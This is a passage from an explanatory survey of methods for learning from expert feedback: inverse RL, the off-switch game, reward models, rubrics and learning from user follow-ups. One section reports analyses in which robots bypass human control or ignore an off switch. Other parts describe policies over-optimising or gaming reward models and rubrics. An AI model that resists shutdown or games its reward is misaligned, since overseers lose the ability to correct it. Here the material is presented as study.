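The system should therefore ask until its confidence is at least 90%, which takes three edits. If the penalty for a mistake were 100 instead of 10, the threshold would be 99%, which would take five edits.

When an AI system decides whether to ask a question, it should consider how much the question will irritate the person. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell gives the example of Clippy, the animated paperclip in Microsoft Word. Clippy always went away when users declined its help, but it offered help so often that it became a joke.

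### When the model of the expert is wrong

Now suppose the clinician cuts these lists from habit, whatever the goal. The three edits then provide no evidence about the goal. The true probability that the goal is brevity is still 50%, and the expected loss from acting is 5, but the system calculates 0.5 and stops asking. More data makes this error worse. After ten edits, the system would put the chance of a mistake at about 1 in 18,000, when it is really 1 in 2.

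The main objection to inferring values from behaviour is that a system with the wrong model of the person will learn the wrong values and may be very confident in them. A partial remedy is to include habit among the possible explanations, though someone has to think of it in advance. Suppose the system starts with a 20% probability that the clinician always makes this edit, whatever the goal. After three edits, the expected loss from acting is 2.7, so the system still asks. After ten, it has risen to 4.1 because such regular behaviour looks more like habit.

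#### Biases that look like preferences

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) applies this kind of remedy to two human failings, false beliefs and temptation. It models temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. With *k* = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the person prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now, while $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23. The person therefore plans to wait for the $110, but takes the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

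In one simulation, a character walked past a doughnut shop on the way to a vegetarian café. Over three trips, the character ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A standard model infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as random error. A model that accounted for temptation gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café. That is not much better than even, so the main benefit of modelling temptation was to prevent a mistaken conclusion about doughnuts. When the researchers asked 120 people to explain similar trips, the explanations they rated highest also involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

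In many cases, there is no agreed answer about what a person's goals are. In Davey's interview *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (2018), Evans describes someone who promises to clean the house but goes to a party instead. This could be weakness of will, or the person may value living for the moment. Evans says the research mostly showed why the problem is difficult.

#### Why more data and simpler explanations are not enough

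Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether a system with unlimited observations could learn people's biases and goals together. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's rationality and irrationality. They suppose that the system knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

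Even this doesn't reveal the reward function, because for every possible reward function some planner produces the same behaviour. Three extreme explanations fit the clinician perfectly:

- The clinician wants nothing and edits mechanically.
- The clinician wants to make exactly the edits they make, and is perfectly rational.
- The clinician wants to avoid exactly those edits, and is perfectly irrational.

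All three make the same predictions, so no further observation can rule any of them out.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By this measure, the three extreme explanations are among the simplest, since each requires little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation also has to specify the person's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward in a realistic explanation gives another that is about as simple, in which the person wants the opposite. The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that realistic explanations are more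 complex.

Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair" in this. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and lapses, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Developers could try to identify a small set of these assumptions and build them into the system. The system would still need them when it asks questions, because an answer is also behaviour. It can treat an answer as evidence of what a clinician wants only if it assumes that clinicians usually know what they want and answer honestly. That assumption seems fairly safe in most professional settings, and much weaker than assuming that everything clinicians do is rational.

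In narrower problems, modest assumptions can be enough to infer an expert's goals. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers yes-or-no decisions in which a person trades one kind of mistake against another. A doctor who treats an obvious infection reveals little about this trade-off, because almost any doctor would do the same. But if a doctor correctly judges the chance of infection to be 10% and treats anyway, they must consider a missed infection at least nine times as bad as unnecessary treatment. The paper proves that such trade-offs are easier to identify from decisions made under uncertainty, and that under some conditions an observer can recover them exactly even when the person's decisions are not optimal.

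### When a system stops deferring

Letting a person switch the system off works like a question, because the person's choice tells the system whether its plan was a good one. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can carry out a plan directly, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let a human decide whether to switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives the incentive to defer as

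Δ = E[*π*(*U*) *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where *U* is the plan's value to the human, E is the robot's expectation and *π*(*U*) is the probability that the human lets a plan of that value go ahead. The robot defers when Δ is at least zero. This is always so if the human is perfectly rational, since the human then stops only bad plans.

People make mistakes, however. Suppose a plan is worth either +10 or −10, and the human makes the right decision 90% of the time. If the robot is 60% sure the plan is good, acting directly has an expected value of 2 and deferring has one of 5. At 95%, acting is worth 9.0 and deferring 8.5, so the robot bypasses the human. It does this whenever its confidence in the plan exceeds the human's 90% reliability. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hadfield-Menell says that a system that keeps learning should be expected, over time, to lose its incentive to accept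 human control.

That is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when it is not. A robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. In 10% of robots, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the robot calculates the risky option as worth 2 or 54. A faulty robot is still uncertain about what the human wants, but it rates the risky option higher either way, so nothing the human says can change its decision. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, which averages to 2.5 per game. Since the human can win at most 2 in any game, they lose on average whatever strategy they use.

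Adding an off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot will ignore it for the same reason. If developers hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can achieve an average of +0.9. But the expected losses return if the robot can avoid being in a situation where the human could press it. The earlier guarantees of deference don't apply because they assume the robot draws correct conclusions about the human's goal.

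Developers can reduce this risk by giving the system a richer model of what people might care about. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found that a robot disobeys too often when its model leaves out some things a person cares about, and becomes more obedient when its model includes irrelevant things. Even then, it achieved more than a robot that followed every order. The paper also proposes a test for missing features. A robot with an adequate model should nearly always follow the first order it receives, so if it calculates a reason to disobey that order, its model has probably left something out. Carey objects that a method designed for some kinds of error leaves the system unsafe when other kinds occur, and would prefer a shutdown mechanism that depends only on a small, carefully checked piece of code.

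### Experiments with people

Much of the theory above rests on imagined or simulated humans. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test with real people, in which 135 participants commanded three simulated robot scouts. The scouts had to cross an unknown map while balancing four goals: saving time, exploring, investigating suspicious devices and collecting resources. They could not see the weights each participant had been given for these goals. In each round, the scouts proposed routes, and the participant accepted or rejected them. The scouts then updated their estimate of the weights, on the assumption that participants chose their feedback to be informative.

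All the scouts used the same learning method, but some explained themselves more than others. The researchers measured the correlation between the scouts' ranking of the goals and the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The correlation was 0.2 when the scouts gave no reasons, 0.4 when they gave a short reason for each proposal, and 0.5 when they also described the costs and their current estimate of the weights. Since the learning method was the same, the improvement must have come from better feedback. The difference between short and full explanations was not statistically significant, though full ones helped participants understand what the scouts were trying to do. Explanations made no measurable difference to trust. The participants were working from weights that the researchers had assigned, which may be easier to convey than their own values.

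*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied assistance games to a far larger problem than earlier studies, which had fewer than 20 possible goals. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see, and there are more than 10^400 possible houses. Both players gain 1 point for each correct block and lose 1 for each incorrect block.

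An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because at the start of training it knew so little about the house that most of its blocks were wrong. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts what the house will look like and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose the assistant's move. With the same simulated builder, the best version of the standard algorithm built 7% of the house and AssistanceZero built 27%.

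The simulated builder also had to resemble a person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared eight models of their behaviour. The two that assumed people maximise reward predicted real actions poorly, built much faster than people do, and produced the worst assistants. Models that combined imitation of the recordings with some planning produced the best ones. These results directly support the objection about wrong models of people and suggest that even a small amount of human data can help.

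For the final comparison, the researchers trained a second assistant to imitate a human expert who had helped people build. Sixteen participants built the same house with each assistant and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | Share of house built, with simulated builder | Actions needed by simulated builder | Helpfulness rated by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
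| Trained to imitate an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a wall was too high and the player broke one or two blocks, the assistant removed the rest of the extra layer. Inferring a goal is supposed to allow this kind of generalisation. But a house has a definite blueprint, so every block is either right or wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chatbots, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the task was completed. Such training would again depend on how closely the simulated user resembled real users.

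### Inferring a reward for language models

PARED, a method from July 2026, applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, describe it in these steps:

1. Developers choose a few measurable features of a reply. The experiments used eight, including its length, its mix of topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another model.
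2. They train a simple classifier to tell expert replies from the model's own replies using only these features.
3. The reward for a new reply is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to its being an expert's.
4. The model trains to earn more of this reward without moving too far from its starting point.
5. As the model changes, developers refit the classifier to its latest replies, and training continues.

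The expert replies are a fixed dataset, so no expert responds to what the model does. The comparison between those replies and the model's current behaviour changes from round to round.

Despite the paper's title, language models stood in for the experts. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations in the main experiment and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote them in another, while Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the results. After ordinary fine-tuning on 4,000 demonstrations, a model with 3 billion parameters won 79.0% of comparisons with its original version, excluding ties. Further training with PARED raised this to 85.8%, so the demonstrations contained useful information that imitation had missed. PARED without the fine-tuning reached only 72.1%. With a different model, PARED raised the win rate from 50.1% to 61.8%, but training directly on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores reached 75.9%. An inferred reward is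 therefore not always better than one that developers choose.

Because the classifier is simple, the researchers could see how the model exploited it. Length had a positive weight, so longer replies could earn more reward. When the researchers did not refit the classifier, the average reply grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 532 in the demonstrations. The classifier came to rate the model's replies as more expert than the experts' own, but the win rate was only 58.1%. With refitting, replies stayed at about 650 tokens and the win rate was 85.8%. When the researchers removed length from the features, refitting made little difference to the win rate (84.6% compared with 83.7%).

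Refitting can correct only the weights of features that developers included. If a clinician replied more gently to frightened patients, a reward built on these eight features would capture that only to the extent that the helpfulness or harmlessness score reflected it.

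## Turning expert judgments and written critiques into a training reward

PARED's classifier could evaluate replies only by eight features its developers had chosen. A reward model can instead learn from an expert's judgments of whole outputs, so nobody has to list in advance what makes an output good. But the reward model's scores are reliable only for outputs similar to those the expert has judged, and training keeps changing the system's outputs.

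### How comparisons train a reward model

An expert usually sees two outputs, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each a score, *r*(A) and *r*(B), and the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the scores into a prediction of the expert's choice:

P(expert prefers A) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B)))

If draft A scores 2 and draft B scores 1, the predicted probability that the expert prefers A is *e*² / (*e*² + *e*) = 73%.

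This is the noisy rationality of the previous section, applied to two options with *β* = 1. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives it by assuming that the expert perceives each output's worth with some random error. Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. The scores therefore rank drafts but don't show whether any of them is good enough to send.

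The training penalty is −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the expert's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the expert picks A and 1.31 if the expert picks B, so unlikely choices change the scores most.

In the standard procedure that Zeng and colleagues describe, developers first train a language model to imitate expert replies, then train a reward model on comparisons, and finally use reinforcement learning to increase the language model's reward. In this last stage, they usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge.

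A reward model can also learn from comparisons that were mistaken or that apply only to some prompts. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose a way to correct this. Given a bad reply, their method searches for a small set of training comparisons that together explain its high reward. It then makes the reward model unlearn those comparisons and retrains the policy on the affected prompts, while keeping its other replies close to what they were. In their experiments, this improved on ordinary training. An expert's early mistake could therefore be corrected after the reward model has learned from it.

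### Over-optimisation

Training favours outputs that the reward model scores highly. At first most of these outputs are better, but later the reward model overrates more and more of them. Over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's scores keep rising while the expert's own scores fall, as happened with PARED without refitting.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) looked for the problem without collecting more ratings. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of them. The two reward models gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other, so some of the apparent progress came from that model's peculiarities.

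*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the classic study of how the decline develops. The researchers replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model so they could measure the true score throughout. The true score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, reached a peak and then fell. The curves also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the height of the peak was predictable.

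More comparisons raise the peak, but only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that the gain in true reward can be at most

*σ* √(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *σ* is the standard deviation of true reward among possible replies, *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different replies, and the policy has no information about the rest. The best it can do is find the best relevant reply among those 2*M*, and the maximum of many random draws from a bell curve rises very slowly with the number of draws. With *p* = 1, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow at most 5.2.

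Developers can also use the formula to decide how far to let a policy move. If *K* grows more slowly than the logarithm of *M*, they miss some improvement, and if it grows faster, they risk over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. It supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons to train much smaller reward models, which then picked the best of up to 8,192 replies to each prompt. The square root of log *M* fitted the peak scores closely, even when random noise changed a third of the labels. But for the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well.

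These results apply to comparisons that developers choose without knowing anything about the rewards, as in a fixed dataset. Aouad and colleagues leave for future work both comparisons that adapt to earlier results and tests on human preferences. The same slow growth may therefore not limit an expert who responds to the current policy.

### Early evidence for refreshing the feedback

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed that a reward model could make human feedback practical for large-scale reinforcement learning. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the one that looked better. They were laypeople with a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and they took three to five seconds for most answers. The reward model learned from their choices while the policy trained against it, and the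 contractors compared new clips of the policy's behaviour throughout training.

With 700 human comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in simulated robot tasks. In most of the seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons produced substantial learning. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons they made themselves in less than an hour. No one had written a reward function for a backflip, and a person could hardly have demonstrated one with the robot's body.

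In another test, a program that knew the true score provided all the comparisons at the start, before the policy had changed. The results were poor, and some of the behaviour was strange. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. Early clips probably showed many lost points and few winning shots, so the reward model would have learned much more about losing than about winning.

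The cause is distribution shift, as it was when the kart fell off the track, but here the shift affects the reward model. New comparisons correct it much as new labels do in DAgger.

Bai and colleagues applied the same principle to a language model at Anthropic. About once a week, they retrained the reward model and the policy on new comparisons, then gave the new policy to the crowdworkers who supplied the feedback. The crowdworkers rated these updated models significantly higher than models trained on a fixed dataset. As the policy improved, the comparisons also included more high-quality replies, which gave the reward model more data for distinguishing good replies from very good ones. The raters were again not experts, and the researchers let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

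### Updating the reward model with written critiques

Because a comparison conveys so little, a written critique may be a better use of an expert's time when the work takes long to assess. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this for tasks where experts can judge quality well but cannot judge enough outputs to train a model directly. Their method is a cycle:

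1. Developers train the policy against a reward model.
2. They stop when over-optimisation begins, or after a fixed number of steps.
3. The expert writes critiques of the policy's latest outputs and scores them from 0 to 100.
4. Developers use the critiques to update the reward model.
5. Training resumes from the current policy.

Stopping in time matters because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse once it had happened.

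Claude models stood in for human experts in both tasks. In the first, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment for each, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Each reward model started as a copy of the policy, so it was a much weaker judge than the expert.

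#### How much the methods recovered

Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for experiment plans, and further training made the outputs collapse into sameness. They treated these gains as the most that training could achieve, and measured the other methods by the performance gap recovered:

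(score reached − starting score) / (best achievable score − starting score)

Recovering 80% of the gap for stories therefore means gaining about 31 points.

In the weak-grader baseline, the reward model received the expert's grading instructions but none of its feedback. The table compares this baseline with the methods that used critiques. Reductions in expert samples are relative to training directly on the expert's scores.

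| Method | Short stories (Qwen3-8B) | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader, no expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Critiques used to improve the reward model's prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Critiques used to fine-tune the reward model | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

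In the main prompt-based method, the expert model read ten graded examples and wrote a rubric, a list of criteria with instructions for scoring them. The researchers generated 10 or 20 rubrics and used the three that agreed most with the expert. This worked much better than the weak grader for stories but no better for experiment plans, possibly because Haiku 4.5 was already a fairly good judge.

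The prompt-based method also gained little after its first update. Once the policy had trained against a rubric, new rubrics based on fresh critiques generally matched the expert's judgments less well than the first rubrics had at the start. The method used about 3,000 expert samples for stories, mostly to choose between rubrics and check for over-optimisation.

Fine-tuning changes the reward model's weights so that it learns to write evaluations like the expert's before giving a score. It needs more critiques at the start, because starting with too few made the reward model agree with the expert less. For stories, the version that used the fewest critiques started with 3,000 and added 1,500 at each update, while the version that closed the whole gap started with 20,000 and added 10,000.

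Ye and Benton also ran an experiment that bears on the value of interaction, using the reward models from successive rounds of the story task to each train a new policy from scratch. The first-round model, which had learned only from critiques of the original policy's stories, did not recover the whole gap, but the second- and third-round models did. All the reward models agreed with the expert about equally well on the original policy's stories, but the later ones agreed more closely after several hundred steps of training. The later models had also seen more critiques in total, so the improvement may not come entirely from critiques of newer stories.

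#### Why critiques did better than scores

Ye and Benton also trained a reward model to predict the expert's scores without critiques. It received as much data as the version that recovered the whole gap, yet the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round. Each update restored its agreement with the expert's scores, but only briefly.

A likely reason is that a score doesn't specify what the expert liked, so the reward model has to infer it. If the better stories in a batch happen to be longer, length will predict the scores quite well until the policy starts making stories longer without making them better. An expert's written criticism of a clichéd ending gives a reason that still applies when the stories change.

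The experiment doesn't fully rule out another explanation. The scores-only model produced a number directly, while the other wrote out an evaluation first, and reasoning before scoring may itself make a reward model harder to exploit. The expert's scores added little once critiques were available. When the researchers trained the reward model with the critiques but without the expert's scores, the policy still recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as with both. Training without scores would suit human experts who can explain what is wrong with a piece of work but cannot score it consistently.

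#### Tracking agreement with the expert

To decide whether a reward model is still useful, Ye and Benton had both judges score several outputs for the same prompt. They subtracted each judge's average from its scores and calculated the correlation between the results. Here is an invented example with four stories:

| Story | Expert's score | Difference from expert's average | Reward model's score | Difference from model's average |
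|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 2 | 70 | +10 | 85 | +5 |
| 3 | 50 | −10 | 70 | −10 |
| 4 | 60 | 0 | 85 | +5 |

The reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.87 with the expert's, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The reward model scores outputs 20 points higher than the expert does, but this doesn't matter, because the training algorithm makes outputs more or less likely based only on how they compare with others for the same prompt. If the reward model tends to give higher scores to the outputs the expert prefers, a small training step should also raise the average score the expert gives.

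In practice, the measure helped choose between similar reward models but did not reliably predict whether the expert's scores would improve. The correlation was sometimes positive while those scores were falling, and a related calculation nearly always predicted improvement. Ye and Benton suggest that some failures, such as incoherent or overlong stories, appear too suddenly for a calculation based on small steps to predict. Measuring the correlation accurately also took about 1,000 expert samples.

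They tried three ways of picking outputs for the expert to critique: at random, by how much the reward model's repeated grades varied, and by how far the model disagreed with the expert. None led to better agreement than the others, although selecting uncertain cases had saved a lot of expert effort in DADAgger. The test covered only the prompt-based method, which uses five to ten critiques at a time. Agreement differed more between two prompts written from the same critiques than between the averages for the selection methods.

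#### What the stand-ins leave open

The experiments covered two tasks, with one or two training runs per method, and runs with identical data could differ considerably. The expert model was also the final judge, so the results measure how well a policy learned one model's standards. Some of those standards came from the researchers, who instructed the story expert to dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musings. The expert's scores for the same story typically varied by 4 or 5 points, but Ye and Benton acknowledge that its preferences are still simpler than those of real experts.

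### Rubrics as rewards

Experts can also write the rubric themselves and have a language model apply it to each output during training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) defines the reward as a weighted combination of criteria. Grading a mathematics problem with a known answer is a special case in which the only criterion is whether the answer is correct.

For the patient who asks about a tablet before an operation, a clinician might give a weight of 0.5 to answering that question, 0.3 to stating the correct fasting time and 0.2 to leaving out unlikely complications. A draft that meets the first and last criteria earns 0.7. The clinician can write the rubric once, and it then applies to drafts they never see.

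#### Why partial credit helps

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, explain why a reward of only 0 or 1 can waste much of the training. Common algorithms generate a group of outputs for each prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If every output in the group gets the same score, the policy learns nothing from it. With a success rate of *p* and a group of *G* outputs, the probability of this is

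*p^G* + (1 − *p*)*^G*

For a hard prompt where each response succeeds with probability *p* = 0.1, all *G* = 8 responses fail 43% of the time. A graded reward can still distinguish a near miss from a complete failure.

Researchers at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to rewrite questions so that a search system would find better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into a rubric of four criteria, such as whether a rewrite kept the meaning of the question, and had a language model apply it. Before training, they checked that the rubric scores matched the experts' judgments. The full reward combined these scores with an automatic measure of search quality.

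Scores differed within 44% of groups under this reward, compared with 6.5% under a reward of 0 or 1. Search results improved by up to 6% on one measure and 6.7% on another. The experts' criteria may account for only some of the gain, because the automatic part of the new reward also gave partial credit, while the rewards it was compared with were all-or-nothing. Although the project was aimed at financial services, the test used general questions from a public dataset.

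#### Writing criteria that hold up in training

Training applies each criterion thousands of times, so a vague one repeatedly rewards the wrong thing. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) describe how experts can test their criteria first. The expert grades a sample response by hand and checks that the judging model gives the same grade. The expert then edits the response so that the correct grade changes, and checks that the model's grade changes too. One criterion told the model to avoid alliteration in a poem, and the judging model marked the phrase "his heart" as a violation. The criterion's author fixed this by defining poetic alliteration more precisely.

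Experts also need to work out what the user wants before they write. For example, if someone asks for help with their Spanish and fluently summarises an economics article in Spanish, they don't need a list of beginner's vocabulary, but a rubric based only on the literal request would reward one.

Mehta and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts, each with 10 to 40 expert-written criteria. The share of criteria it met on new prompts of the same kind rose by 15.5 percentage points. It also improved by 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside tests of following instructions. The gains on outside tests are the stronger evidence because they show that the model learned more than how to satisfy the experts who wrote its training criteria. These figures compare the model before and after training, so they don't show how much of the improvement depended on experts writing the criteria.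 The researchers work at Surge AI, which sells expert-written training data.

*Autorubric* (2026) reports a smaller effect with another set of expert criteria. The average rubric score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 over 25 training steps. This gain is probably slightly overstated, since the researchers used the same prompts to choose the best of ten versions of the model. The score on the training prompts rose for three passes through the data and then declined.

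#### Over-optimising a rubric

A policy can exploit a rubric, like any other reward model, by meeting many small criteria in an answer that is poor as a whole. Mehta and colleagues warn that partial credit can go to answers that are confidently wrong. They therefore advise making each criterion the smallest unit that is still meaningful, and no smaller.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) goes further by using a language model to combine the 20 to 30 narrow criteria for a prompt into two to five broader ones. The judge then gives each broader criterion a single yes or no. The study checks the resulting models against standard benchmarks and physicians' criteria that were not used in training. These independent checks matter because a rubric's own score can't reveal over-optimisation.

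Another approach is to revise the rubric as the policy changes. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) learns its criteria from published expert writing, including academic papers and prize-winning fiction. It repeatedly looks for criteria that separate the experts' text from the model's latest attempts and trains the model to meet them, stopping when it can find no clear difference between the two. Like PARED, it needs no new work from the experts. Writing improved greatly in all three areas tested, though the researchers caution that the learned rubrics may favor their own model and do not fully capture expert quality.

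### Learning from what people say next

People who use a language model often correct it without intending to train it. They ask for a shorter version, report an error or complain that it ignored an instruction. Models can usually act on these corrections within the conversation, but they don't retain them after it ends.

#### Training on follow-up messages

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the follow-up message to change the model's weights. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only yes or no. The method shows the model the objection and recalculates the probability of each word in the original reply. The training signal for a word is

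log(probability with the follow-up) − log(probability without it)

If the probability of the first word after "YES" falls from 50% to 10%, the signal is log(0.1 / 0.5) = −1.6, and training makes that word less likely in similar situations. Words that become more probable get a positive signal. The model itself interprets what the user meant, so this method uses no separate reward model.

The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations containing about 50,000 follow-up messages. The table shows results for two of the models. Higher scores are better.

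| Test | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Hard mathematics and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 |

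Most of the gains were modest, and the smaller model became slightly worse at mathematics and coding. The conversations came from a collection that others had filtered for signs of feedback. With a random sample of unfiltered conversations, the larger model still improved a little in helpfulness and following instructions but lost 0.6 points in mathematics and coding. Messages that only changed the subject had almost no effect on the training signal.

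The replies in these conversations came from older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the new models learned from a fixed dataset of users' reactions to other models' mistakes. Training the 4-billion-parameter model only to imitate the old replies cut its helpfulness score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the benefit came from the users' reactions.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested truly interactive learning only with AI models playing the users. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, an AI judge preferred the adapted model's replies to the original's more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user's preference reversed after 250 exchanges, the style of the model's replies soon reversed too.

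#### Training a model to use feedback

A model can learn from follow-up messages only if it understands them and acts on them. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* that leading models from 2025 often failed to do so on hard problems. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the same wrong answer after receiving precise corrections to its mathematics.

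The Google DeepMind researchers trained models to use feedback. A student model attempts a problem, and if it fails, a teacher model gives a hint without revealing the answer. The student earns a reward if it reaches the correct answer within a set number of turns. The same model can serve as both student and teacher, since the teacher's only advantage is that it has seen the solution. Checks suggested that the teacher gave the answer away in about 0.3% of cases.

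After this training on mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a difficult mathematics test with a teacher. It also made better use of hints in subjects it had not trained on. Its average score across abstract puzzles, competitive programming and linguistic problems rose from 31.9% to 38.9%, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the same mathematics made no difference. Two-thirds of that gain came from the linguistic problems. In another experiment, a student that also learned to predict the teacher's comments could later criticise and improve its own work.

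This training changes how well a model responds to corrections, but the model still doesn't retain what the teacher says in a particular conversation after it ends. Klissarov and colleagues describe making such lessons permanent as an unsolved problem. They also ask whether the training might encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people regardless of the facts. This is a concern for work with human experts, who are sometimes wrong. The teacher in these experiments always had the right answer, so the model rarely encountered wrong corrections and had little reason to learn to question them.

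Training on ordinary users' messages has a related weakness. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could gradually steer a model towards unsafe behavior, because the method doesn't distinguish helpful feedback from hostile feedback. It also treats clinicians and patients alike, so a hospital that adopted it would have to decide whose messages should train the model.

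## Choosing which cases the experts see

A hospital's drafting system can produce far more replies than its clinicians have time to check, so the hospital needs a way to choose which ones they see. In active learning, the system or an algorithm makes that choice. It scores each case in a pool by how useful an expert's answer would be, sends the highest-scoring cases to the expert, retrains the system on the answers and rescores the remaining cases.

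### Uncertainty, disagreement and coverage

A common rule is to ask about the cases where the system is least certain. Developers often measure uncertainty by entropy,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the system gives to answer *i*. Suppose the system sorts patients' messages into urgent and routine. If it gives each answer 50%, the entropy is 1 bit, the highest possible with two answers. If it gives one answer 90%, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and at 99% it is 0.08 bits. *REAL* (2023) lists two simpler measures, the probability of the best answer and its lead over the second best. With only two answers, all three measures rank the cases in the same order.

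Selecting cases by entropy tends to produce near-duplicates. If the system is unsure about one message on travel vaccines, it is probably unsure about fifty others, and the expert may have to read them all. *Active Data Discovery* (2022) calls this lack of variety the main drawback of uncertainty-based selection. Selecting by entropy also favours cases that are ambiguous for everyone, where an expert's answer may not settle the next similar case.

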